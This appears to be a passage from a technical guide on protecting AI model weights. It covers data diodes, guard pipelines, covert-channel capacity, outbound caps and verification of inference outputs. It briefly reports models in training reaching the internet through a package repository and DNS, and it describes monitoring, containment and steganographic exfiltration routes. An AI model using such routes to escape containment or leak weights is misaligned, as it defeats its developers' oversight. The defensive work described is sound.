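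The direction of a data diode depends on its purpose. Power plants often point theirs outwards, so that engineers elsewhere can read the plant's instruments but nobody can send it commands. A developer that copied this design would protect its enclave from intruders but would not stop the weights from being copied out.

Ordinary network protocols do not work across a diode. TCP, which carries most internet traffic, starts with messages in both directions, and the sender repeats any data that the receiver does not acknowledge. Diode products therefore put a proxy computer on each side:

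1. The sending proxy accepts a file over an ordinary connection and acknowledges it.
2. It splits the file into numbered blocks, adds repair blocks and a checksum, and sends everything across.
3. The receiving proxy rebuilds the file from the blocks that arrive, verifies the checksum and passes the file on.

Repair blocks are necessary because the sender gets no report of which blocks were lost. Suppose a file has 1,000 blocks and the link loses one block in a thousand at random. Without repair blocks, the whole file arrives only 37% of the time. With ten repair blocks, and a code that can rebuild the file from any 1,000 of the 1,010, about one transfer in 100 million fails. Real losses tend to come in bursts, often because the receiving proxy cannot keep up, so operators also limit the sending speed and repeat important files on a schedule.

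An assessor should trace every cable and management port on the two proxies, because a shared administration network would restore the return path. A firewall with a one-way rule is no substitute for a diode, because anyone who can edit the rule can reverse it.

### The Pump and the timing of acknowledgements

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, examines the problem of acknowledging messages sent from a low system to a high one. The low system needs acknowledgements to determine when it may delete a message and whether the high system has crashed, but a Trojan horse on the high system can signal to the low one by varying how long each acknowledgement takes.

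Kang and Moskowitz calculated that such a channel can carry at most 1/t bits per unit of time, where t is the time the fastest possible acknowledgement takes. If acknowledgements take at least a millisecond, a Trojan horse could send at most 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

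Their remedy, the Pump, is a trusted device with a buffer between the two systems:

1. The low system sends a message. The Pump stores it and returns an acknowledgement of its own.
2. The Pump passes the message to the high system, and deletes its copy once the high system acknowledges it.
3. The Pump paces its acknowledgements to the low system by the high system's average speed, with random delays added.

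The low system can therefore detect only a blurred average of the high system's behaviour, and it receives none of the high system's content. If neither side contains a Trojan horse, the Pump barely reduces performance. The laboratory completed a hardware version in January 2004 and the Navy accredited it, according to *The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck.

The Pump narrows the timing channel without closing it. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012) likewise describes it as mitigating the channel. A Trojan horse could refuse messages for longer than any random delay the Pump adds, until the buffer filled and the low system noticed. A diode has no such channel, so it is the better choice for training data and code, where repair blocks and scheduled repeats make delivery reliable enough. A Pump makes more sense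 for small messages that must not be lost, such as security alerts sent to a more restricted log server.

### A guard as a pipeline

A guard divides its work among several programs, each of which hands its output to the next. For a file of evaluation scores leaving the enclave, the stages might be:

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Receive | Accepts the file and ends the enclave's network connection there |
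| Parse | Reads the scores into a fixed template and rejects anything that doesn't fit |
| Filter | Checks the range of each score, the number of digits and the daily total |
| Review | Shows the rebuilt file to the named approver, or applies a standing approval |
| Release | Sends exactly the file that passed review |

These stages apply the release procedure described earlier at the network boundary, where a job that reads weights cannot avoid it. The guard works only if data must pass through every stage in order, which Bell–LaPadula labels are poorly suited to guarantee.

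*Security Anti-Pattern*, an article on a security blog, explains why Bell–LaPadula labels cannot force data through a guard's filter. Take a guard that moves data up from a less sensitive network, with its incoming process labelled Unclassified, its virus filter Secret and its outgoing process Top Secret. The star-property lets the incoming process write to the filter, as intended, but also lets it skip the filter and write directly to the outgoing process. No other choice of labels would help, because Denning's second condition always allows the direct flow. The article mentions a workaround using categories, but this needs a looser category rule than Bell–LaPadula's, such as the one SELinux applies to containers.

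Logging causes more trouble because every stage has to send records to a logging program, and a monitoring program has to query every stage and receive its state. A program that exchanges data with all the stages must be exempt from the star-property, and an attacker who takes it over can use it to move data around the filters.

A guard at the exit of a weight enclave is an even worse fit, because its purpose is to move data from a higher label to a lower one. The process that does this has to be exempt from the rule against it, so the labels no longer restrict that process.

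Type enforcement has no levels, so an administrator can permit each step and nothing else. In this illustrative SELinux policy, each stage reads from one queue of files and writes to the next:

```
allow receive_t received_t:file { create open write };
allow parse_t   received_t:file { open read };
allow parse_t   parsed_t:file   { create open write };
allow filter_t  parsed_t:file   { open read };
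allow filter_t  filtered_t:file { create open write };
allow review_t  filtered_t:file { open read };
allow review_t  approved_t:file { create open write };
allow release_t approved_t:file { open read };

neverallow ~review_t approved_t:file { create write append };
neverallow release_t { received_t parsed_t filtered_t }:file { open read };
```

A working guard also needs rules for directories, libraries and the network, and only `release_t` should be able to use the outgoing network card. *Security Anti-Pattern* proposes splitting the logging program into one small piece per stage and sending the log entries through the same filters as the data. That suits a guard whose logs belong on the receiving side, but at the exit of a weight enclave the logs should normally stay inside.

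The article's author worked with a tool for designing SELinux guards, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but the argument follows from the rules themselves. The author also concedes that type enforcement can force data through every filter but cannot ensure that the filters work. A defender can test whether the order is enforced by stopping the filter and submitting a dummy file, which should then get no further. Testing the filters themselves requires submitting files that break each of their rules.

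All of this depends on the guard's kernel. A developer can protect against a kernel flaw by running the stages on separate machines connected by diodes, so that an attacker who controls the last machine cannot reach the first.

### How governments test these devices

Governments call guards and similar devices cross-domain solutions. In the United States, the NSA has run a programme called Raise the Bar since 2018 to strengthen them. A laboratory assesses each product, and assessors then examine each installation, because a sound product can still be installed with bad rules or a stray cable. The NSA keeps a list of accepted products and another of products that agencies should phase out.

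Four design principles of the programme are useful even to a developer that never buys a listed product. A guard should have redundant checks, so that one failure does not open it, and it should always run them. Independent teams should write the checks, since two copies of one program share its bugs. No route should bypass the checks.

In its public guidance on importing and exporting data, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends converting each complex file to be imported into a simple format, sending the result over a one-way link, and verifying it on the other side. Simple formats are easier to verify because a plain text file has far fewer places to hide malicious code than a word-processor document. An AI developer could convert web pages to plain text outside the enclave and check the encoding and length of each file inside. This would prevent attacks on the software that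 reads the files, but it would not stop text written to poison a model.

There is little public evidence on cost and delay, partly because the NSA restricts the programme's detailed requirements and test reports. NIST's discussion of AC-4, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, describes the capabilities of high-assurance guards as "generally not available in commercial off-the-shelf products". A developer should therefore expect to pay for specialised equipment and for custom filters for its own file formats. The older examples of Blacker's long evaluation and Bellovin's abandoned project at AT&T are also discouraging.

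In the best-known failures of separated military networks, data bypassed the boundary devices. In 2008 a worm spread from a USB drive into classified American networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network onto recordable discs. A developer that installs an excellent guard but leaves USB ports working on the machines behind it has the same weakness.

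### Matching each flow to a connection

An inventory of what crosses the enclave's boundary can be short, and each entry should have one permitted route.

| Flow | Route | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, in | Screening outside, then a diode | Poisoned text that looks normal |
| Code and packages, in | Testing and signing outside, then a diode | Signatures, again, inside the enclave |
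| Prompts, in | Diode or guard | Attempts to redirect the model |
| Evaluation results, out | Guard with a fixed template | Messages encoded in the scores |
| Generated text, out | Guard and outbound cap | Collections large enough to train another model |
| Checkpoint to another enclave, out | Encrypted drive with two custodians | Custody of the drive, and separate delivery of the key |
| Checkpoint to anywhere else, out | Prohibited without a senior release decision | Backup, support and crash-report tools that make their own copies |
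| Interactive login, both ways | Prohibited | Maintenance accounts |

A data diode suits imports because the developer can plan them in large batches and the sender needs no reply. At ten gigabits a second, 100 terabytes of training data would take about 22 hours to transfer. Drives could carry the same data, but someone could copy a checkpoint onto a drive and take it back out. A developer that imports by drive should therefore destroy each drive inside the enclave.

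The diode enforces Bell–LaPadula but not Biba's integrity rules. It does not check whether imported material is safe, so malicious code can pass through it as easily as training data.

Serving a model requires an outward path, because an inference server with only an inward diode could receive prompts but not return answers. The developer can add a second diode pointing out, with a guard in front of it. This diode stops outsiders from attacking the enclave through the exit, but the two diodes together make a two-way connection, so only the guard and the outbound cap limit what leaves. The guard can check that an answer is text of a permitted length, but it can't reliably detect whether the choice of words encodes a few bits of the weights.

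### The network in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 sets one boundary inside another. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which can cover several sites. Thiergart and colleagues describe this network as air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. When traffic between sites leaves a building, it must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

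Each weight enclave sits inside that network and must fit within a single facility, with no direct network link to another enclave. Only signed code may run in an enclave, and any transfer too large for its outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, even though it describes code entering them and model requests crossing their boundary. An assessor should therefore check what crosses the boundary rather than rely on the developer's term for the separation.

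The SL5 Network contains nothing that the public can reach. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that uses its best models mostly to do its own research, so the outward path only has to serve staff and other internal systems. A company that also sold access to such a model would need a second copy of the weights on servers connected to the internet. A thief would go after that copy, so the enclave's protections would matter much less.

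The draft's AC-4 policy applies only to incoming data. The staging area is physically separate from internal systems, and people review whatever the automated screening flags. The draft doesn't specify how cleared data moves from the staging area to internal systems. A data diode would fit, since NIST's discussion of AC-4 includes hardware that enforces one-way flow.

To stop weights from leaving, the draft relies on the enclave's isolation and its bandwidth limit. The limit comes under a different control, SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration. The draft suggests processing results before they leave so that they stay under the limit, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. It also keeps NIST's requirement for regular exfiltration tests, and each organisation chooses how often to run them.

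The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and they write that most controls from existing high-security baselines are necessary too. It should therefore not be read as rejecting labels for outgoing data, which, unlike walls, a developer can add to a finished network. The latest edition appears to be a web version from the SL5 Task Force (2026), updated on 4 June and still numbered 0.1.

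According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note on the website of the law firm Wiley, NIST writes in its draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, that their security will "sometimes" include physical air-gapping. The stated purpose is to keep training sets untainted and legally compliant, so here too the concern is with what enters the data centre.

### What isolation costs researchers

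Guards and data diodes disrupt training across several sites more than any other work. Machines that train one model together normally exchange gradients at every step, and those gradients need the same label as the checkpoint. If each site has its own enclave, the gradients would exceed the outbound limit and have to be moved on drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning could work with a daily exchange on physical media.

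If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would run 8,640 steps between daily exchanges. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that separate groups of machines could train a language model well while exchanging updates only about every 500 steps. A daily courier would deliver updates about one-seventeenth as often. The draft acknowledges that distributed training may prove infeasible under its rules, and asks for evidence on whether a long-distance link could ever be safe enough against a hostile state. Until someone answers that question, a developer planning an SL5 site has a strong reason to put all the accelerators for its largest training run in one place.

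Researchers can no longer try things quickly, because the draft bans interactive coding in the enclave. To look at a different layer of a model, a researcher has to change the script, get it tested and signed, and submit it again. If that takes an hour, someone who now tries 20 versions in a day would manage about eight. Researchers can do much of the debugging outside the enclave on a small or public model. The developer can also sign a general analysis program once and let researchers choose the layer and prompts through a settings file, provided the reviewers consider every combination of settings the program accepts.

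### OpenAI's isolated training

OpenAI has reported some of these costs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it said that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume. A significant number were still waiting in August. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost. Some of it came from rebuilding clusters already in use, which a developer designing a new site would avoid.

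Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that by October, models in training were using a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. This turns a two-way flow into an import. A model learning to search needs pages to read, and a developer can bring those in beforehand, even through a diode.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation that OpenAI uses during research. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break out, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from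 18 November, sets out the full arrangement.

OpenAI tightened these controls after models under development had reached the internet through supporting services, once through a software package repository and once through DNS. Both services are easy to overlook because every cluster needs them and neither is an obvious route out. A weight enclave can run its own copies of both, importing packages through the diode and using a DNS server that never forwards queries outside. An assessor should list every service that machines on both sides of the boundary can contact, including those for time, licences and logs.

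OpenAI built this isolation mainly to contain models, but keeping a model off the internet also blocks one route for stolen weights. The isolation applies to the research stage. When employees start using a model in their daily work, before its public release, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. Someone assessing a developer with a similar arrangement should find out where the weights are at that stage, and whether the servers that run the model for staff restrict outbound traffic as strictly as the training cluster did.

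## Measuring covert channels and capping outbound traffic

A guard can check the format of an evaluation score or a generated answer, but a program that reads weights could still hide a few bits in either one. Programs on a shared machine can also signal to one another through disk space or delays, which labels do not cover. A developer therefore needs to estimate how fast each channel could leak data, and to limit the total that can leave. Slow channels mainly threaten short secrets such as encryption keys, but an ordinary network connection could leak a whole model in hours.

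### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in 1973. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on, even to the program's owner. If files and messages are blocked, the program could still encode the data in the bill it sends its owner, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the changes. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because the program is supposed to send one, and the load on the computer a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

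An inference server's answers are a legitimate channel in this sense. Covert channels come in two main kinds:

- **Storage channels** use something that one program can change and another can read. Suppose a job labelled (Weights, {Alder}) and an Internal job share a scratch disk. The Internal job cannot open the other job's files, but it can ask how much space is free. The answer changes when the weight-reading job creates a large file.
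- **Timing channels** use delays. If the two jobs share a link to storage, heavy reading by one slows the other, which can measure the delay with a clock.

Neither example breaks the star-property, because the system does not put labels on free space or on the speed of a link.

### Listing what programs share

Richard Kemmerer published a systematic way to find such channels in 1983, called the shared resource matrix. Each row is a property of something that programs share, and each column is an operation they can perform. An R means that the operation reveals something about the property, and an M means that it can modify the property. A small part of the matrix for a cluster might look like this:

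| Shared property | Create a file | Ask for free space | Submit a job | Read from storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free space on the scratch disk | R, M | R | | |
| Next job number | | | R, M | |
| Load on the storage link | R, M | | | R, M |

An analyst looks for rows in which a weight-reading job can perform an operation marked M and a less restricted job can perform one marked R. The two jobs also need some way to coordinate, and a timing channel needs a clock. The "create a file" operation is marked R for free space because it fails when the disk is full, so hiding the free-space figure would not close that channel.

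Some channels are indirect. If the scheduler records a failed file creation in a job's public status, anyone who reads the status learns something about the disk. Kemmerer's method adds these indirect reads to the matrix until no more appear.

The matrix is much shorter for a weight enclave where every machine has the level Weights, because no Internal job runs there. The analyst can concentrate on what the enclave shares with the outside, such as a storage array, a scheduler or the exit link.

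### Estimating capacity

For a simple storage channel, the maximum rate is roughly

rate = b / (t_change + t_read + 2 t_switch),

where b is the number of bits per signal, t_change and t_read are the times needed to change and read the property, and t_switch is the time the processor takes to switch between programs. If these times are two milliseconds, one millisecond and one millisecond, each signal takes five milliseconds. At one bit per signal, the channel can carry 200 bits a second.

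Other programs also use the disk, so some signals will be wrong. If a fraction p of the bits are flipped at random, Claude Shannon's theory of communication multiplies the rate by

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a 10% error rate, this factor is 0.53, and the capacity falls to about 106 bits a second. The defender should use the lowest error rate the system is likely to have, since a disk that is busy at noon may be quiet at night and cause fewer errors.

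The Orange Book, whose 1985 edition is the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), includes a guideline for judging such figures:

| Maximum rate of the channel | What the guideline advises |
|---|---|
| More than 100 bits a second | The rate is "high", and a multilevel system should not contain such a channel |
| Less than 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most settings |
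| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit the channel's use, wherever possible |

The guideline has no firm rule for rates between 1 and 100 bits a second. Removing some of these channels would slow the system too much, so it relies on auditing instead. The 100-bit figure comes from the speed of many computer terminals at the time, so it has no special significance for protecting weights. Both thresholds are advisory. The binding requirements were to search for storage channels from class B2 upwards, to search for timing channels as well from B3, and to estimate or measure the maximum rate of each channel.

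### Removing, slowing or auditing a channel

An administrator can remove the covert channel through the scratch disk by giving each label a fixed share of the space. The free space reported to an Internal job then depends only on Internal files. This wastes space whenever one label's share is full while another's is empty.

To slow the channel, the system can update the free-space figure every ten seconds and round it to the nearest tenth of the disk. The 11 possible values carry at most 3.5 bits per update, or 0.35 bits a second. The rounding is essential because an exact count of free bytes could carry dozens of bits at once. The system would also need to limit what programs can learn from failed file creations. Designers can slow timing channels by making clocks less precise. Digital did this in its VAX security kernel, with a method Wei-Ming Hu described in 1991 as "fuzzy time".

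At 0.35 bits a second, the channel is acceptable in most settings under the guideline but still worth auditing. The system could record jobs that repeatedly create and delete large files. Auditing doesn't stop a leak, however, and a 256-bit key would leak in about 12 minutes.

### How long a leak would take

The time to leak a file is its size in bits divided by the channel's bit rate. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The third column of this table is for a 100-megabyte adapter, and the last is for a terabyte model compressed sixteenfold, to 62.5 gigabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed by about that much or more with little loss of performance.

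| Rate | 256-bit key | 100 MB adapter | 1 TB model | Same model, sixteenfold smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a second | 4.3 minutes | 25 years | 250,000 years | 16,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | 2.56 seconds | 93 days | 2,500 years | 160 years |
| 1 megabit a second | Under a millisecond | 13 minutes | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | Under a microsecond | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 8.3 minutes |

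A covert channel whose bandwidth the Orange Book calls high would therefore be disastrous if it leaked a cryptographic key, but it would be almost irrelevant to the theft of a large model's weights. Military designers worried about slow channels because many of their secrets were short. A developer with limited time should first limit ordinary outbound bandwidth, since a single gigabit connection is ten million times faster than a channel at the Orange Book's upper threshold.

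Slow channels still matter when a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, and needs only the key. They also matter when many machines leak at once. Ten thousand servers each leaking 100 bits a second would together leak a megabit a second, enough to send the compressed model in under six days. All that data has to leave the site, so a limit on total outbound traffic protects against channels the analyst has missed.

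### Deriving an outbound cap

An outbound cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a network in a given time. To choose one, a developer needs three figures:

- S, the smallest size at which a stolen copy would still be useful
- T, the time a theft should take at minimum
- N, the amount of data that has to leave each day for legitimate work

The cap C must satisfy

N ≤ C ≤ S / T.

If N is greater than S / T, no cap can both allow the work and delay a thief for long enough. The developer then has to reduce the output, accept a shorter delay or add other defences.

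The choice of T depends on how quickly the developer could detect and stop a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks that last days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model has lost its value by the end. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of detecting a theft each day, so the chance of missing it for T days is (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 5%, a theft lasting 5.8 days has a 74% chance of succeeding, while one lasting 90 days has a 1% chance. The real probability will vary from day to day, and an attacker who has disabled the monitoring may reduce it to almost zero.

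Suppose the developer chooses 90 days. For a terabyte of uncompressed weights, the cap would be 11 gigabytes a day, or about one megabit a second. If the thief can compress the weights sixteenfold, the cap has to fall to 694 megabytes a day, or 64 kilobits a second.

That is enough for a laboratory whose staff read the model's answers themselves. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 0.7 megabytes of text, so the lower cap would supply more than 900 people. The same cap would be much too small for a large group of AI agents working outside the enclave, because they can process text far faster than people.

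If several sites hold the same model, a thief could take a different part from each, so the developer has to divide the daily cap among them. If ten sites each had a cap of 694 megabytes a day, a thief could take the whole compressed model in nine days. A cap based on a large model also does not protect a smaller one on the same network. At 694 megabytes a day, a thief could take the 100-megabyte adapter in about three and a half hours.

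### Whether a cap can work for a public service

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, argues for capping outbound data from servers that answer the public. Greenblatt argues that a company's best model might generate only about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, because if customers wanted far more output, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger model.

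Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the servers could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, it would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that the approach could cheaply force thieves to defeat a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that limiting uploads would be useful even without such a guarantee.

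Later traffic estimates are less encouraging. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte. A cap that allowed this much traffic would delay a thief by about one day, or an hour and a half if the weights were sixteen times smaller. The traffic figure is a rough extrapolation from another company's token counts. It covers all of OpenAI's models and sites, so any one site would send less.

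A reader of Rinberg's essay thought both figures were more likely between one and ten terabytes, with the traffic figure applying to each data centre. Larger models would help the defender only if traffic grew more slowly than model size.

Another reader objected that customers would notice if a thief used all the traffic for a day, because every request would fail. Rinberg agreed that a thief was unlikely to use all of it, and suggested multiplying the delay by ten if a thief could use only a tenth. Rinberg still preferred to plan for the worst case, because the limit then does not depend on anyone noticing the theft. In that case, stealing the compressed model would take 15 hours at a tenth of a terabyte a day, which is still too fast for many security teams.

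Compressing the answers could allow a tighter cap. Greenblatt proposed keeping a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, both inside and outside the protected network. The strong model writes an answer, and the weak model inside encodes it by how predictable each word is. An identical weak model outside uses the same predictions to recover the text. Rinberg's group tested several versions of this idea:

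| Method | Compressed size | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| General small model | 18% of the original, on chat data | The exact answer |
| Small model with an adapter for the topic | About 9–10%, on chat data | The exact answer |
| Strong model shortens its answer before compression | About 3%, on mathematics and code | A reworded answer |
| Small model asks the strong one ten yes-or-no questions | 0.06–0.4% when it works | The small model's revised answer |

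The last method is not ready for customers. It recovered 23–72% of the problems that the small model first got wrong on easier benchmarks, and 7–38% on harder ones. Exact compression to a tenth of the original size is more practical and would lengthen the delay for a terabyte model from one day to ten. If a thief can compress the weights sixteenfold, however, the delay falls to 15 hours. On these figures, a busy public service cannot rely on a cap alone.

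### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 limit

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic called them more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had compromised much of its system would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had also forced staff to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks.

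In a February 2026 report on sabotage risks, Anthropic described the controls as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they would prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. A cap limits how much data can go to any destinations that such a block leaves open.

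None of these documents gives a rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic lists bandwidth limits among ten controls and redacted caveats on six of them, though the blogger could not tell which six. The company still does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and says that no frontier developer meets that standard.

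It is also unclear whether the bandwidth limits apply on other companies' machines. In 2025, Anthropic said that partners hosting its models must have equivalent security controls, and named several, including access approval and audit logging. The list does not mention bandwidth. An assessor should ask what the limit is at every site that holds the weights, which traffic is exempt, and when the limit was last tested.

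The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further, requiring hardware to enforce the limit on outbound traffic from weight enclaves so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. The draft assumes that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where this is not true. It doesn't specify a rate, so each organisation calculates its own from its model's size and the threats it faces.

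The draft describes attackers who may spend years on one operation, so T should probably be measured in years. If T is two years and the model compresses to 62.5 gigabytes, the cap is 86 megabytes a day, enough text for about 120 people reading full-time. The draft suggests staying within such limits by sending only a high-level experiment plan out of the enclave and having less capable models outside carry it out.

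### Building and testing the limit

The device that enforces the cap has to be separate from the servers it limits, since an attacker who controls a server's kernel can remove any limit set there. It can be very simple. Rinberg suggested that the program could have fewer than 200 lines, or that the wire's capacity could set the limit. A serial connection at 115,200 bits a second carries at most about one gigabyte a day, because each byte needs two extra bits. At that rate, even the compressed model would take about two months to send. Greenblatt proposed splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre among several monitors from different manufacturers, so that one faulty or compromised device could not hide the traffic.

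The cap should limit both the total sent in a day and the speed at any moment. Legitimate traffic comes in bursts, so a developer can use a token bucket, which lets unused allowance build up to a fixed maximum. The device should count everything it sends, including addresses, error messages and repeated packets, because these can all carry hidden data.

Packet timing can also carry data. A 64-kilobit link sending 1,000-byte packets sends eight a second. If the timing of each packet could convey ten bits, it would add 80 bits a second, or about 0.1% of the link's capacity. This would hardly help someone stealing weights but could leak a key in a little over three seconds. The device can close this channel by sending packets of equal size at fixed times, with dummy packets when it has no data to send.

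To test the limit, a defender can give a tester root access to an isolated host in the enclave and have the tester send random data to a test receiver as fast as possible. The amount received should never exceed the cap. The tester should repeat this:

- through every exit at once, to confirm that the cap applies to their total
- after restarting the device, in case its daily count resets
- after switching to the backup connection, which may have no limit
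- while the normal monitoring is off, because the cap should not depend on it

A cap does not stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt accepts this weakness but considers it less serious than losing the weights, because the developer has a chance to discover the intruder and cut off access.

### Checking that answers really came from the model

A thief who controls an inference server could hide parts of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Filters that look for strange text catch only crude attempts. Rinberg and colleagues instead check whether the model would have produced the answer it appears to have given. The check works because a language model's choices depend only on its weights, the prompt and a random seed, apart from small rounding differences between machines:

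1. The inference server generates an answer using a known seed.
2. A separate verification server, with its own copy of the model, processes the prompt and the finished answer together. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating text one token at a time.
3. For each token, the verifier estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose it with that seed.
4. The verifier flags tokens that rounding differences are unlikely to explain.

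A thief can still hide a little data where two tokens are almost tied, because an honest server might have chosen either. The aim is to limit how much can leak this way.

The scheme depends on a verifier that the attacker does not control. Rinberg and colleagues propose running it on isolated hardware with different software, so that one flaw is less likely to compromise both servers. The attacker must not be able to choose the seed either, because selecting among many honest answers would convey information. The verifier needs a copy of the weights, so it must also be inside the enclave. The check does not help if the model reveals its weights in its normal behaviour, because the verifier would reproduce the same answer.

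Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, making a theft at least 200 times slower. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of results gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. A developer would have to measure the rate on its own traffic, because staff might be able to investigate the alarms at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

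The paper's example of a one-terabyte model also needs a correction. It gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, and says that a theft would take about one day without verification. A thousand gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days. If the unit is gigabytes, the example is correct, and verification extends the theft from one day to more than 200.

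The 200-day estimate applies if the thief sends the weights at full size. If the thief first shrank them sixteenfold, the same protection would last about 12 days. That would still give a security team much longer to respond than the hour and a half with the cap alone, provided the method works as well on frontier models as on the much smaller ones tested.
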